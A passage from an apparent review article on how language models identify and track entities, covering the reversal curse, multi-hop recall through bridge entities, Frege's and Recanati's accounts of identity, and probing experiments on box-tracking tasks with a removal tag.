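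A broader study found less clear-cut results. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used sentences that mention real people, places and organizations to test whether the vectors for mentions of the same entity form a cluster. They gave each model every sentence twice and took the mention's vector from the second reading, so that it could reflect the whole sentence. A perfect score of 1 means that all of an entity's mentions are grouped together, with no others mixed in.

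Across five models, scores for individuals with varied names ranged from 0.66 to 0.8, well above those of methods that use only the words. Scores were lower when the names had little spelling in common. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés", scored 0.5 in Llama-2-7B. The models did better at the opposite task of separating individuals with the same name, scoring 0.8 to 0.9. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at the input but clearly separated by layer 8.

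Sakata and colleagues first reduced each vector to 20 dimensions by choosing the directions that best separate the labeled individuals. The clusters therefore show that the vectors contain information about identity, but not that identity is the main thing they encode. Some of that information could also come from the topic, since sentences about a basketball team tend to mention basketball whichever name they use for the team.

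### From a description to an individual

"The founder of Paisley Park Records" refers to Prince without naming him. To identify the founder's sibling, a model has to retrieve both the fact that Prince founded the label and the fact of who his sibling is. Researchers call the unnamed individual who links the two facts, here Prince, the bridge entity.

The Patchscopes technique can show when the bridge entity becomes readable. Researchers copy a vector from the question into a placeholder in another prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the placeholder stands for. If the model writes about Prince, the vector contained enough information to identify him, even though the question never named him.

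In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies in which the bridge entity became readable in early layers and the answer in later ones. In some of these studies, moving vectors from later layers back into earlier ones improved the answers, as if the model had found the bridge entity too late to use it. Both findings suggest that a model works through a multi-hop question one step at a time.

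Liu and colleagues tested this picture on questions that need up to four facts. They considered only those that the model had answered correctly, and recorded the average layer at which each individual first became readable. In Llama 3-8B, the order reversed as the questions got longer:

| Facts needed | First bridge entity, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
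| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

A model that worked through the chain one entity at a time would have to find the first bridge entity before the final answer. An older model, GPT-J-6B, did follow this order on average, though the answer sometimes came before later bridge entities. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained when the researchers filtered out unreliable output.

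Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many facts suggested by the question's wording, including some from later steps, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. Disrupting early activations at the end of the question did more harm than disrupting them at the subject's name in GPT-J-6B, particularly for long questions, but less harm in Llama 3-8B. Weaker models may therefore rely more on something like an educated guess.

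Liu and colleagues found no reversal in questions that need two facts, so the simple picture still holds for a single description. But their account also allows a model to link "Paisley Park" to "Tyka" without going through Prince. This weakens one of the safeguards in RippleEdits, because a model that could name the sibling of Paisley Park's founder before an edit may have used such a link. In that case, there is no reason to expect an edit to Prince to change the answer.

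Two-step recall is also unreliable. Llama 3-8B got 420 of 1,029 two-fact questions wrong although it could answer questions about both facts separately. (Models also tend to learn a fact in one direction only, a problem known as the reversal curse, so a model might know what Prince founded but not who founded Paisley Park Records.)

Models trained on enough multi-step questions do seem to work through them step by step. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" With enough training questions, the models reached 100% accuracy on new combinations of up to four facts. They found the bridge entities, such as Robert, one after another in successive layers.

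In the larger of two invented worlds, learning to answer questions with three facts took ten times as many training examples as questions with two, and questions with four facts took a hundred times as many. Most of the increase came from the growing number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in the four-fact questions, the original amount of training was enough. Models are unlikely to get this much practice from ordinary text, which may be why those trained on it also use less orderly methods.

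### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for where two-step recall breaks down. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. They kept 5% of the facts out of the combined questions, so the model learned those facts only on their own. They then tested it on new combinations, and did the same with a second model, described below.

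| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model that reuses its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combined questions | Used in combined questions | Succeeds | 100% |
| Learned only on its own | Used in combined questions | Partly succeeds, after longer training | 97% |
| Used in combined questions | Learned only on its own | Fails | 97% |
| Learned only on its own | Learned only on its own | Fails | 84% |

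The standard model fails when the second fact, the one about the bridge entity, is one it has never had to combine with another. It can still use such a fact in the first step to find the bridge entity.

By layer 5, the standard model had a readable vector for the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced this vector with one for the same individual from a different fact. For Prince, this would mean replacing the vector produced by "the founder of Paisley Park Records" with the one produced by "the singer of *Purple Rain*". The replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly early in training but usually didn't later, and the model's success on new combinations rose at about the same time as this change. The model had learned to use much the same vector for an individual regardless of which fact identified them. This goes beyond paraphrase invariance, because the two facts have different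 meanings.

The problem is in the upper layers. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into a word. A linear formula predicts what they do almost perfectly. In a combined question, the upper layers have to look up a new fact about the bridge entity, which they have learned to do only for facts that appeared in combined questions.

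The model that reuses its layers passes its vectors through the same four layers twice, so the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. This works only if the bridge entity's vector resembles the vector for the individual's name. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the model that reuses its layers. Reusing layers also helped with real facts from Wikidata, although accuracy on the hardest combinations was only 62% to 66%.

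If large models work in a similar way, a model could identify the right individual from a description and still not reach everything stored under the name. It would have a vector for Prince in its middle layers, but the facts about his siblings would be available only in the lower layers, when the text contains the name "Prince".

The same problem could explain why edits fail under descriptions. Cao and colleagues applied ROME to layer 5 of Llama-2-7B and MEMIT to layers 4 through 8. In the similar Llama 3-8B, the bridge entity first becomes readable at around layer 5 on average, so in many questions Prince might appear too late for the edited weights to take effect.

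### An individual or a spelling?

A vector a model produces at the end of "Eiffel Tower" might represent the tower or just store the words. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of a name they could recover from such a vector.

They took the vector at the last token of a name in a news text and fed it to the same model as if it were an input word, followed by a second vector trained to make the model write out the name. The second vector was the same for all names, so it could not supply any particular one. The model received only these two vectors in one version of the test and also received the original text in the other. As a control, they tried to recover random three-token strings in the same way.

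| What the model had to write | From the vector alone | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Up to 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token strings | 9% | Up to 19% |

The low scores for random strings show that the vector at the end of a name holds more than a record of the last few tokens. A name's frequency in typical training text also mattered more than its length. But part of the 65% is easy to get, because the rest of a name can often be guessed from its last token. That token's vector scored 33% even before any layer had processed it.

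Some of the wrong answers are more informative than the scores:

| Original name | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Major | John Major |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| WARSAW | WAWRZAWA |
| IGLS | GLIS |

Rangoon and Yangon are the same city, so that vector must have held more than a spelling. Mancini and Mazzone are different men, both from Italian football, which suggests that the vector identified the kind of person but not the individual. "GLIS" has the right letters in the wrong order. "WAWRZAWA" looks like a misspelling too, but is also close to "Warszawa", the city's Polish name. The vectors seem to mix identity, category and spelling. The test also favors spelling, since it counts "Yangon" as a mistake and trains the second vector to reproduce the exact name.

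In a further experiment, Morand and colleagues trained a linear formula on 50 examples to turn a landmark's vector into its country's, and the model then wrote the right country 74% of the time. Averaging the vectors over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover but the country harder, as did cleaning up the vectors with a trained filter. This partly separates spelling from knowledge, since the vectors that were best for spelling a name were not the best for retrieving facts about what it names.

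The researchers also used their method to read the vectors inside a sentence, layer by layer. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the model Phi-2 produced these readings at "Lights":

| Layer | Reading |
|---|---|
| 6 | City of Lights |
| 11 | Paris, the City of Light |
| 21 | City of Lights |
| 26 | Paris |
| 32 | Paris |

The description leads to the name, although not steadily. This is an easy case because "City of Light" is a common nickname that often appears next to "Paris", so a model could connect the two phrases without working out which city the description fits.

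## What happens when a model learns that two names belong to one individual?

Many pairs of names for one individual rarely appear together, unlike "City of Light" and "Paris", so a reader can know both names without knowing that they belong to the same individual. Suppose a student has read that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read, without realizing that both names refer to the same Roman. The student would learn something from "Cicero is Tully" but nothing from "Cicero is Cicero", although both sentences relate one man to himself.

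The logician Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes Frege's solution, which gives a name two kinds of meaning. A name's reference is the object it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that object. "Cicero" and "Tully" have the same reference but different senses.

If a language model always gave "Cicero" and "Tully" identical vectors, it would process "Cicero is Tully" exactly as it processes "Cicero is Cicero", and it couldn't identify what the student had missed. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) builds the difference between such statements into a formal system, with language models as an example. It treats Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star) as two separate states directed at one planet. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" therefore requires a record of what established it, while "Hesperus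 is Hesperus" holds without any evidence.

### Linking files and merging them

In *Mental Files and Identity*, Recanati describes the student as having two files for one man. The student can combine information within a file but not across files, and so can't conclude that some bald man was well-read. Learning that Cicero is Tully makes that inference possible, but philosophers disagree about how.

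According to P. F. Strawson, the two files merge. He imagined someone copying everything from both cards onto a new card with both names, then throwing the old ones away. Recanati prefers linking, an idea he takes from John Perry, in which both files stay but information can now flow between them.

One reason to prefer linking is that a link is easy to undo if the identity statement turns out to be wrong. Recanati also thinks that several files for one individual can be useful. Someone who sees a man cutting his grass and recognizes him as Noam Chomsky has one file for what they see and another for what they already knew about Chomsky, and they can keep both. The exception is what Recanati calls an encyclopedia entry, a general file for everything a person knows about an individual, however they learned it. A person should have only one of these for each individual, and Strawson was writing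 about files of this kind.

Both accounts predict that the student will now infer that a bald man was well-read. They come apart in other situations:

| Situation | If the files are linked | If the files have merged |
|---|---|---|
| The identity turns out to be false | Removing the link restores two separate files | Someone has to work out again which fact belongs to whom |
| Another person doesn't know the identity | The separate files help to predict what that person will think | The merged file doesn't show which facts go with which name |

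People must be able to make some inferences without a premise stating that two names refer to the same individual. To infer "someone was bald and well-read" from "Cicero was bald" and "Cicero was well-read", one has to take both sentences to be about the same Cicero. Adding the premise "Cicero is Cicero" doesn't help, because one would then need further premises to connect its names with those in the other two sentences, and so on forever. Recanati concludes that we must take everything in a mental file to be about one individual from the start. A language model must likewise have some default way of treating two occurrences of "Cicero" as referring to one man.

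*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies the theory of mental files to AI systems but warns that files are a metaphor. It is useful to ask which of these patterns a model's answers and activations fit.

### The reversal curse

Training a model on an identity statement can have surprisingly little effect. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The researchers intended each description to fit exactly one person.

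There were 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences are reversible. The researchers then tested the largest GPT-3 with new wordings:

| Order in training | Test in the same order | Test in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
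| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Other sizes of GPT-3 and Llama-1 showed the same pattern. The model could apply what it had learned to newly worded prompts, but only when the name and description came in the same order as in training.

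GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence about identity than the results with the invented celebrities. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and the model may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals. A parent and child are also two different people, not one person with two names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that even sentences with "is" can't always be reversed. For example, "Mara is a nurse" doesn't imply that every nurse is Mara.

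These are old models, but the experiment is still useful for finding the cause. A model that learns by predicting the next token gets practice at producing the description after the name, and nothing in that practice requires it to produce the name after the description. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this explanation with GLM, a model that can also learn by filling in blanks from the words on both sides. They used the same celebrities, with the name first in training:

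| Model | Training task | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Predict the next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Fill in blanks | 72% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | Predict the next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Fill in blanks | 63% | 74% |

So the failure depends on the training task. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the failure to word order, and finds that models understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

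### One record or two?

A model that can go from name to description and from description to name might have a single record linking the two, or it might have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse to find out which.

The first finding was that a model has to practice producing the name. When training sometimes hid the name, BERT-Large answered 86% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly and Gemma-3 4B answered 45%. When training hid other words but never the name, both scored 0%.

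They then compared a model's activations just before it completed a fact with its activations just before it completed the reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't pick out a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right models, the change looked like a jump to an unrelated fact, while in the fill-in-the-blank models it looked like a jump to another fact about the same individual.

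Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two entries, as if a fact had been copied onto a second card without linking it to the first. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The model is about to produce different words in the two cases, so its activations would differ somewhat even if both answers came from one record. The researchers also acknowledge that their probe could have found only a linear relationship.

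A model also has to learn what an identity statement means. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 only on equations between logical formulas, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)", where T is true and F is false. They then used a probe to predict from the model's vectors whether two new formulas had the same truth value, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

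| Equations in training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| a = b | 50.5% |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3% |
| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7% |
| All of these | 98.8% |

Reversed equations did not help on their own. The model needed equations like "a = a", which Frege considered uninformative. They are uninformative to someone who already understands the equals sign, but they seem to be a good way to learn what it means. However, formulas are not names, and ordinary text contains few sentences like "Cicero is Cicero".

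### Is it a failure of binding?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the reversal curse starts with how a model represents individuals. They first removed names, giving each individual and each relation a single learned vector, and trained a standard transformer on facts of the form "individual, relation, individual". The training data included facts about some individuals in both directions and about the others in only one direction, and the model had to supply the reverse.

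The models identified the right individual well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where always ranking that individual first scores 1 and always ranking them second scores 0.5. The models still worked from left to right, so left-to-right prediction can't fully explain the reversal curse.

Wang and Sun then gave every individual a two-part name, like a first name and surname, and shared each part among ten individuals. Accuracy on the reversed facts fell to 0.0%, and they suggest two causes.

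A model can represent the same individual inconsistently. When it reads a name, it forms a vector for the individual in its lower layers, but when it is about to produce that name as an answer, the individual's vector is in the upper layers. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two vectors alike, so the model may be unable to use what it learned about an individual as a subject when that individual is the answer. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in two-step recall.

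The other suggested cause is entanglement, in which learning about one individual disturbs what the model has stored about another. Let a and b be the vectors for two individuals, and α and β the activations of the neurons that produce them. If L is the model's error and η is the size of a training step, one step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction for a. The second is a correction meant for b, and it disappears only if α·β is zero, meaning the two patterns of activity don't overlap. Mentions of people with similar names tend to activate some of the same neurons, so training on facts about one John Smith can alter the vector for another.

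To test for inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained the model to predict the vector that its own lower layers produce for the right individual, instead of that individual's name. This forced the two vectors to match, and the model began to reverse facts that it had seen in only one direction. It did worse with more layers and with more people sharing each part of a name, as one would expect if entanglement accumulates. When 20 people shared each part, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

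To reduce entanglement, researchers replaced part of the network with a memory layer, which activates only a few of its very many units and so keeps different names apart. This improved the results by a large margin. Making the network wider helped only a little, even when it had almost as many parameters as the version with the memory layer. A memory layer without the new training task didn't help at all, so inconsistency appears to be the main obstacle.

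This is good evidence that consistent vectors for individuals make reversal possible, but weaker evidence that inconsistency causes the curse in large models, which Wang and Sun did not examine. They also admit that their solution relies heavily on human design. They had to know in advance where in the network the vectors for individuals would be, and the memory layer relies on every individual having exactly one name. They warn that the layer would hinder learning if there were synonyms. "Cicero" and "Tully" would pose this problem, because the layer keeps different names apart even when they belong to one individual.

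### An identity stated in the prompt

Models do much better when the identity is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used the invented celebrities again, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on the sentences or put all the sentences in the prompt. The model then had to match a description with one of four names, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

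The model's accuracy on reversed facts was almost perfect when the sentences were in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, and the correct name had never appeared there.

Learning from the prompt can also improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the reversals and other inferences it could draw from sentences in its prompt, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well as using the prompt. The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning on the original data was smaller for made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

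A correct reversal in the prompt still doesn't show that the model has linked two files. The name and the description are in the same sentence, so the model can find the description and copy the name beside it. The pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists would be enough. A harder test would give each name its own fact before stating the identity:

> Mara Quill was a nurse. Wren opened a bakery. Mara Quill is Wren.

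If a model correctly answers what the bakery's owner used to do, it has combined facts stored under two names. It would need "nurse" from a sentence that doesn't contain "Wren".

Some developers avoid relying on the model's activations to link two names to one individual. *ContextFact* (2026) is a memory system for conversational agents that stores records outside the model. When a new record comes in, a language model checks whether it concerns the same person, object or event as an existing entry. If so, the system adds the record to that entry and updates the entry's name and description, much as in Strawson's picture. The model's instructions include warnings that different names may refer to the same thing, and that a shared owner or topic isn't enough to make two things identical.

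### When the names are not interchangeable

Two names for one individual are interchangeable in some sentences but not in others. If Superman is a hero, then Clark Kent is a hero. But "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, because she may not know that they are the same man. Philosophers call a context referentially opaque if swapping two expressions for the same individual can change whether the sentence is true. Verbs such as "believes" and "wants" create such contexts.

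Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large represent the difference between sentences where replacing a name with a matching description preserves the meaning and sentences where it doesn't. They used pairs such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept those that the model could already match. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", since she might be a neighbor of Gagarin's who doesn't know he has been to space.

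A probe took the model's vectors for both sentences and predicted whether the sentences were equivalent. With short sentences, it could succeed just by detecting a verb like "wants". The researchers therefore also joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording in only one of them, so that the probe had to detect where the change was.

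| Sentences | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 100% |
| Joined, equivalent | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Joined, not equivalent | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| Joined, overall | 50.4% | 51.0% |

Overall, the probe did no better than guessing. In a test of both models without a probe, equivalent sentences were no more similar to each other than sentences with different meanings.

The models may still have encoded the distinction, because the probe used only one vector for each sentence and the information could have been elsewhere. The task is also subtle enough that Wu and colleagues expect untrained people to call many of the opaque pairs equivalent. They report signs that the models could learn the distinction if taught it directly.

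Evidence on newer models is thin. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) gives an example in which Devon knows that if Olga is a client, she is a student. The models it tested concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student, which follows only if Devon also knows that she is a client. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) adds similar examples and attributes the errors to the architecture, which it describes as purely extensional, meaning sensitive only to what expressions refer to. That claim is too strong, because a transformer's vector for "Clark Kent" depends on the words before it, so nothing prevents the model from treating the name differently after "Lois Lane believes". A few errors by models from 2024 can't show what the architecture rules out or how today's models would perform.

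### What a successful merger would look like

These experiments suggest several tests of whether a model has learned that Mara Quill is Wren. The model should use facts stated under either name to answer questions about the other, including facts it learns later, regardless of which name came first. It should not do this if the text says only that Mara is Wren's sister, because pooling facts about any two people mentioned together would not show that it had learned the identity. If Tom knows Mara but has never heard the name "Wren", and someone tells him that Wren opened the bakery, the model should not infer that he knows Mara opened it. If the story later reveals that Mara and Wren are different people, the model should reassign each fact to the person it describes.

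Merging in Strawson's sense would make the last two tests hard to pass, because the new card no longer shows where each fact came from. A model also can't merge two names that appear earlier in a prompt, because their vectors can no longer change. It can leave a pointer from one name to the other, which would be linking, or gather the facts about both into a new vector at a later word. Recanati allows for something similar, a third file for "Hesperus/Phosphorus" that includes the two original files. Training, however, changes the weights, so it could give the two names a single record.

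The two names therefore don't need identical vectors, and it would be better if they didn't have them. Activation patching would be a better test. Both versions of the story would use the three sentences about Mara and Wren and say near the beginning that Tom was a plumber, but the second would end with "Tom is Wren". Replacing the vector at the final "Wren" in the first version with the one from the second should make the model answer that the bakery's owner used to be a plumber, and it should still answer that Mara was a nurse. That would show that the vector holds a link and that the facts stay where they were, although the link might use only Tom's place in the story.

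To study identities learned in training, researchers could start with the neurons that Yona and colleagues found. They could teach a model an invented alias for Barack Obama, using sentences that state only the identity, and then check whether the Obama neuron responds to the alias. If it does, reversing the neuron's sign should impair the model's recall of facts about Obama under both names. If recall under the alias is unaffected, the model has probably stored those facts a second time.

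## Does the model keep one individual while its properties change?

Mara is the same person after she leaves her job at the hospital, although "nurse" no longer describes her. A transformer could track this change by storing an updated representation of her at each later mention, or by leaving the facts where they were first stored and working out which still apply when it answers a question about her.

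Experiments on this question usually use containers instead of people, because it is easy to say exactly what a container holds after each step. The container is the individual, and its contents are the properties that change.

### From beakers to boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for changing properties inside two older models, BART and T5. Their texts described seven beakers of colored liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix. A probe took the vectors at a beaker's first description and had to predict what the beaker held after the instructions. (This could work because BART and T5 have an encoder in which later words affect the vectors of earlier ones.)

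The probe got about 75% of the beakers completely right, but always predicting their original contents would have scored 62.7%. The probe was right about all the beakers at once only 8% of the time in BART and 14% in T5.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reexamined these results. Each instruction changes at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers still had their original contents. Another quarter had become empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. These two easy kinds made up 87.6% of the cases, and the probe scored 86.8% on them. On the rest, where the answer depended on combining the initial description with the instructions, it scored 3.1%.

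This didn't show that the models were unable to track states, because the test may have been flawed. Kim and Schuster therefore designed the boxes task as a better test. A text describes seven boxes with up to three objects in each, then lists up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to name everything in a given box. No single operation empties a box, and a bell is no more likely than a book to end up in Box 4. They also reported accuracy by how many operations had affected the box. This matters because, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out, a model can answer a question about an untouched box by copying from the initial description.

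GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents of the boxes. The strongest GPT-3.5 model tracked changes, and after seven operations on a box it still listed the contents perfectly more than a quarter of the time. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that following variables through a program might be good practice for the task. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 on examples, it learned the task almost perfectly, but only if it started from its pretrained weights.

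### Gathering the facts when the question comes

These results say little about how the successful models did it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B as they worked on prompts like this one, shortened here from seven boxes to four:

> The lamp is in Box 0, the shoe is in Box 1, the drum and the kite are in Box 2, the coin is in Box 3. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the kite from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

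The right answer is the shoe, the ring and the lamp. A model that updates a running record would know by the last full stop where everything is, before it learns which box the question is about. To find out whether models do this, Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the":

| Probe | What it has to predict | Right answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
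| Global | Which box each object is in, if any | Shoe, ring and lamp in Box 1; drum in Box 2; coin in Box 3; kite nowhere |
| Local | Whether each object is in the box asked about | Yes for the shoe, the ring and the lamp |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions each object | Yes for all six |

The global probes did badly. Their accuracy in CodeLlama stayed below 0.3 on objects that the text mentioned, where guessing would give about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the vector carries some information about the other objects, but hardly any about which boxes they are in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

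The figure of 0.9 slightly overstates how well the probes work, because most objects in a text are not in the box asked about, and a probe can be right about those by predicting that they are absent. When the local probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right 57% of the time. Tang and colleagues found far lower precision at the operations themselves. If "Put the ring into Box 1" led the model to store a new list for Box 1 at that point, probes there should find the shoe and the ring. But when those probes predicted that an object was in a box, they were right only 13% of the time in CodeLlama and 15% in Llama.

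A model could still apply the operations one by one in successive layers after the question arrives. In that case, the contents of Box 1 before the lamp was added should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues looked for this sequence, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and did not find it. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from across the text in parallel once the question identifies the box.

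*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained other transformers to follow rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. Some learned a more orderly method, combining neighboring rearrangements into larger ones until a single rearrangement covered the whole sequence. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models don't do this because the boxes texts name the objects in every operation. The word for the answer always appears in the text, so the model can look for it there.

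One weakness of the study is that the models didn't do the task very well. Tang and colleagues ran the probes with no worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, CodeLlama listed the exact contents of a box after one operation only 5% of the time, or 13% when empty boxes are excluded. It often named either the original object or the new one but not both. Llama was right 29% of the time without examples and 91% with two. A model that has seen examples might do the task differently, and at least one of the team's other measurements on CodeLlama changed when they added examples.

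### The removal tag

The model handles an object added to a box much like the objects in the initial description. It uses an order index to find the added object, as it does for people and drinks in the lookback experiments, and this index lies along the same directions in the residual stream as the index for the original objects.

Removal is harder to explain. After "Remove the kite from Box 2", the text still contains the words that put the kite in Box 2. A model that gathers facts by looking back at earlier text will find those words, so something has to stop it from answering "kite" when asked what is in the box.

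Tang and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the removal sentence. In CodeLlama, adding the sentence made most of the objects in the text more likely as the next word, probably because it made the task clearer. The removed object gained least, so it dropped in the ranking. Oddly, it also dropped, though less far, when the question was about a different box, so the model seemed to be removing the kite from the whole scenario and not just from Box 2.

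To find the source of this effect, they trained probes to classify every pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. In the removal sentence, the word "kite" and the number "2" both carried this information. When they erased it at "kite", in an early layer, the kite reappeared in the model's answer. Erasing it at "2" did not bring the kite back, although the probes had read the information more accurately there. So the model relies on a removal tag attached to the object's word.

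The vector at "kite" is a poor place for a tag because "kite" comes before "Box 2". A tag there can mark the kite as removed, but it can't use this sentence to identify the box the kite is leaving.

In the original boxes task this causes no errors, because each object is only in one place. Tang and colleagues identified three situations in which it should cause errors, wrote 300 texts for each, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. They also tried erasing the tag in the cases where the model made this mistake.

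| Situation | Example | Left out by CodeLlama-13B | Left out by Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired by erasing the tag (CodeLlama, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. An instruction removes the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Two objects with one name | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. An instruction removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73%, 74% |
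| An object that comes back | The peach leaves Box 1, and the next instruction puts it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24%, 50% |

It is impressive that looking inside a model led to mistakes that the original task could not have revealed. But the three cases are not equally good evidence. Someone told to take a hat out of a box that doesn't contain it might reasonably assume that the speaker got the box number wrong, and take the hat out of Box 3. A model that leaves out the hat could be correcting the instruction in the same way.

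CodeLlama made mistakes when the peach returned, but Llama hardly ever did, so the larger model must have some way of putting the later instruction ahead of the earlier one. Erasing the tag repaired relatively few of CodeLlama's mistakes. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to get the two instructions in the right order, which removing a tag can't do. Llama's repair rate was 50%, but that is based on only about three failures.

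### Two pills

With the pills, the instruction makes sense because one pill leaves Box 0 and the other stays in Box 3. Yet CodeLlama lost both pills more than half the time, and Llama did so more than a quarter of the time.

The tag explains how this can happen. When asked about Box 3, the model can retrieve "pill" from that box's description, but it also retrieves the tag from "pill" in the removal instruction. The tag lowers the probability of the word "pill", whichever pill the word refers to, so removing the pill from Box 0 also makes the model less likely to answer "pill" for Box 3.

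In the other two cases, the model might have identified the right hat or peach but got its location or what happened last wrong. Here it confuses one thing with another because they share a name. The risk with Mara and Wren was the reverse, that the model would treat one person with two names as two people. The confusion here also bears on what the tag could represent, since a signal about one particular pill should not affect the other.

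Erasing the tag brought the missing pill back in about three quarters of the failures, so it is hard to blame them on something else. However, the texts use "the pill" both times, and by Heim's rule a definite phrase should send the reader to an existing card. A careful reader might therefore wonder whether the writer had put a single pill in two boxes. "A pill" and "another pill" would have made a fairer test, and it would be useful to know whether the model still makes the mistake with that wording.

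Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3.5 on a somewhat similar task. In one version, a text could contain a big brain and a small brain, and an instruction could refer to "the brain" if the box it came from held only one. The model had to use the state of the box to work out which brain was meant. It did better than their random baseline, but its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. The answer could still use adjectives to distinguish the brains, whereas the two pills differ only in location.

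The models don't rely entirely on words. In both the pill and the hat cases, Llama made far fewer mistakes than CodeLlama, and the removed object generally dropped further in the ranking when the question was about the box it had left. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence of a second mechanism that does depend on the box but is too weak to override the tag. They couldn't trace the remaining steps from the tag to the answer. The tag isn't specific to models trained on code, since Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed the same drop for objects removed from other boxes.

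The same test would be easy to run with people. Suppose Mara and Tom are both nurses and the story says that Mara has given up nursing. If the model records this with a tag on the word "nursing" or "nurse", it might also treat Tom as no longer a nurse.

### Swapping boxes without repacking them

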